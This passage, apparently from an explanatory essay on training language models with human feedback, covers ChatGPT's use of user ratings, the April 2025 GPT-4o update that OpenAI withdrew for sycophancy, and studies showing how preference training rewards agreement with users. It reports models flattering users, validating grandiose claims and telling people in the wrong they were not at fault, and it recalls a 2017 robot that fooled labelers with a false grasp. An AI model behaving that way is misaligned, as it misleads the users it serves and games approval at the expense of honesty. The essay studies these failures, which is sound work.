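Anthropic competes partly on its reputation for safety, so its founders benefit when people see their early work on scaling as safety research. Researchers at OpenAI also had ordinary scientific reasons to scale up models. One reply to Christiano's account pointed out that Radford introduced GPT's pretraining method in work unconnected to alignment.

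Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. Musk, a cofounder of the company, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on safety, was among three witnesses who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling that mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman rejected the accusation and testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

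Witnesses under oath have more reason to be careful than podcast guests, but each side called witnesses who helped its case, and the testimony was about how executives ran the company. Altman's later need for money could explain why OpenAI sold models trained with RLHF, but not why Christiano proposed the idea in 2015, before he worked there.

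## User feedback as a training signal in ChatGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT using judgments from paid labelers. Once hundreds of millions of people were using the chatbot, the company could also collect judgments from them at almost no cost. In April 2025, it released an update trained partly on users' ratings, then withdrew it within days because the model's responses had become too flattering.

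### From a conversation to a new version

Use of the product can feed training in five steps:

1. Conversations supply training material. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out.
2. Users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out.
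3. Users choose between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. Lambert once received such a pair from two test versions and found them very close in content, which makes the choice a noisy piece of data.
4. The ratings enter the reward, so training favors answers that users would probably rate well. OpenAI confirmed this for the April 2025 update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
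5. Live tests compare versions. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users, which engineers call an A/B test, and looks at their ratings, their side-by-side choices and how they use it.

OpenAI has described side-by-side choices only as a measure used in live tests. Whether its reward models also learn from these choices is unconfirmed, and Lambert wrote that companies differ on this. Businesses that build on the API share feedback only if the account's owner opts in, so the ratings come mainly from individual users.

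User feedback is attractive because of its scale. When the April update came out, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand had rated a single answer, OpenAI would have had 500,000 ratings a week and would have passed the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 in three weeks. Lambert put the price of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars.

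A thumbs-up is less useful than a comparison because it rates one answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to pairs. A developer can train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up and use the prediction as a reward, or use an algorithm designed for feedback on single answers, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. OpenAI has not explained how it turned the clicks into a reward.

### Labelers with instructions and users with a button

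InstructGPT's labelers had written instructions, which they could follow even when they personally preferred another answer. ChatGPT users rate answers without such instructions, so they click thumbs-up when an answer solves their problem, but they may also do so because it praises their ideas, such as a business plan.

Users have some advantages as raters because they know what they meant by a prompt and can find out whether code runs or a recipe works. OpenAI said the ratings were often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a person who asked for advice may not learn for weeks whether it was good.

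Users who rate ChatGPT's answers are always judging responses to their own prompts. Lambert listed as an open question, inspired by John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also compare the answers, because a separate judge might be less inclined to reward agreement with the writer. Using a separate judge is awkward in a long conversation, since the writer has to wait for the judge's choice before continuing.

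### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one model. After supervised fine-tuning, they applied reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight of each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

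The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

As an invented example, suppose the old reward scores a frank answer 0.6 above a flattering one, and three separate changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.25. The frank answer still leads by 0.35 with any one change and by 0.10 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.15. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would not have seen this reversal.

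OpenAI's checks before the release gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Live test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Experts who talked to the model by hand | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Tests specifically for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but did not explicitly include it in hands-on testing. Some of the expert testers were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style.

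*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that the testers had been told to focus on tone and style, but OpenAI did not write that. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts had doubts. It released the update because users in the live test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model was soon validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. In one example, which Lambert took from The Verge, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

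OpenAI published two explanations that week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, offer a choice of personalities and arrange more testing by users. Willison called this post "relatively thin" and compared the longer second post, published on 2 May, to a good postmortem of a service outage.

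In the first post, OpenAI said it already used ratings to teach its models, while in the second it said the update added the signal from ratings. Both can be true if OpenAI had used ratings before in some other way, but the posts leave this unclear.

The case is also weaker evidence against user ratings than it first appears. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and wrote that ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so generally. It did not publish a version of the model trained without the new signal, so readers cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

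The evidence about the release process is firmer, because OpenAI was describing its own decisions. In its live test, OpenAI checked whether users liked a model that it had trained partly to be liked, so a flattering model could pass for the same reason that flattery had succeeded in training. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm caused by malicious users, but flattery put the users themselves at risk.

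OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat a model's personality, reliability and honesty as possible reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and fuller release notes. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. OpenAI also learned that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

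Concern about such conversations continued after the update. Kashmir Hill's New York Times article "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which revisited the April episode and identified areas that might need more scrutiny or oversight.

### Evidence that comparisons reward agreement

Researchers had shown before 2025 that sycophancy did not come only from thumbs-up feedback. Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five leading assistants on varied writing tasks and found sycophancy in all of them, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). They also examined the human comparisons that Anthropic had released. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that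 optimizing against preference models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

The crowdworkers who wrote the prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness data also chose between the replies, so the finding doesn't show whether a separate judge would have favored agreement as much.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. For a prompt in which the user states something false, they divided the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the error. Light training increases agreement if the reward model gives the agreeing answers a higher average score than the correcting ones. The size of the increase depends on the starting model and the KL penalty.

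Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 0.1 higher than every correction, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy agrees 40% of the time, and with β = 0.05 it agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, because it gave the correct facts a high probability, the best policy at β = 0.1 would agree 0.27% of the time. A small bias in the reward therefore matters most on questions where the starting model had a substantial chance of giving either answer.

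Under heavier optimization the averages are no longer a safe guide, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate.

A simple majority preference for agreement in the human data may also be too weak to make the average reward favor agreement. For example, a dataset might have ten pairs, each with one agreeing answer and one correction. In nine pairs, 60% of labelers choose agreement, and in the tenth, 99% choose the correction. Agreement wins 54% of all the votes. But on the Bradley-Terry scale, a 60% preference is a gap of only 0.41 and a 99% preference is a gap of 4.6, so the average gap slightly favors correction. By this reasoning, labelers' firm rejection of the worst flattery can outweigh a mild general preference for it.

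Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user dispute the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

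The reward models favored correction on most prompts but sycophancy on about a third, though all the questions had a factual answer to check against. A company's private reward models may do better or worse.

Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.1. Agreement is hard to detect because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They also conjectured, but did not test, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because people who share a misconception will reward an answer that repeats it.

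In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal advice, which, unlike factual questions, often has no right answer. Across 11 models, they found that AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers Reddit users had voted to be in the wrong. The models told these writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases, as classified by an AI judge.

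The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In the first, people read a made-up dispute and either a flattering or a critical reply. In the second, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects in the first experiment were larger, at 62% and 28%.

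In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to return to it. A live test like OpenAI's would have counted all of this in the model's favor. The experiments measured intentions right after the conversation, so they cannot show whether people still had the same opinion of the chatbot a month later. OpenAI said it would start to weigh that kind of long-term satisfaction.

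### Human judgments in training by 2026

Training now combines human preferences with rewards that a program can check and judgments from AI models. The main advantage of AI judgments is price, and Lambert estimated that one from a leading model costs less than a cent. A $500,000 contract, which Lambert described as small, buys at most about 500,000 human comparisons or at least 50 million from a model.

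AI judges are now also used for tasks that have no single right answer. For each prompt, a model writes a rubric, a checklist for scoring answers. If a museum curator requests five obscure artifacts from different cultures, the rubric might strictly require exactly five artifacts and, less strictly, descriptions that hold a visitor's interest. A judge scores each answer against the rubric, and the scores become the reward. Lambert reported that such rewards produce meaningful gains in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

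The order of training has also changed. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 uses preference reward models only in the final stage, alongside problems with checkable answers, to refine a model that has already learned to reason. In 2026, several developers trained specialist models in separate fields and then taught one general model to imitate them all. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 combined nine specialists, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combined more than ten.

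Lambert judged that models now write most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning because they do it better than most people. For comparisons, academic studies find that AI judgments work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nvidia has combined comparisons from Scale AI's workers with AI judgments in some of its models. Developers of the newest commercial models don't publish their mix of human and AI data.

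Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but biased. The research on sycophancy is a reason to doubt that human data has little bias. More data averages out labelers' random mistakes, but if 55% of labelers prefer flattery, more data only makes the reward model score flattery higher more consistently. AI judges may not avoid this bias, since developers have trained many of them on human preferences, and Cheng and colleagues found that the leading models are sycophantic themselves.

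### Approval and the aim of 2017

Christiano and colleagues wanted people to convey goals that they could recognize but not write down. Before the April update, OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic, but training on user ratings taught the model to flatter. The labelers in 2017 approved of the robot's false grasp because the camera angle deceived them, whereas users who approved of flattery could see the answer and liked it.

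Whether those users got what they wanted depends on when they are asked, and ratings record only their first opinion. A person in Cheng's experiment preferred the reply that endorsed his side of a quarrel, but might have preferred a different one if he had later lost the friend. Lambert noted that work on fitting models to human preferences has drifted from the abstract goal of alignment towards making models more effective for users, and that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model meets the criteria its labelers were given.

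The episode also supports part of the original idea, because people noticed a failure that the automatic tests had missed. Experts first thought the model felt wrong, and then the public noticed too. The 2017 team had advised collecting new judgments as the policy changes, and OpenAI acted on new judgments within three days. These judgments were mostly remarks in ordinary language, which no reward model had learned from. OpenAI afterwards promised a procedure under which such remarks can stop a release even when the ratings are good.
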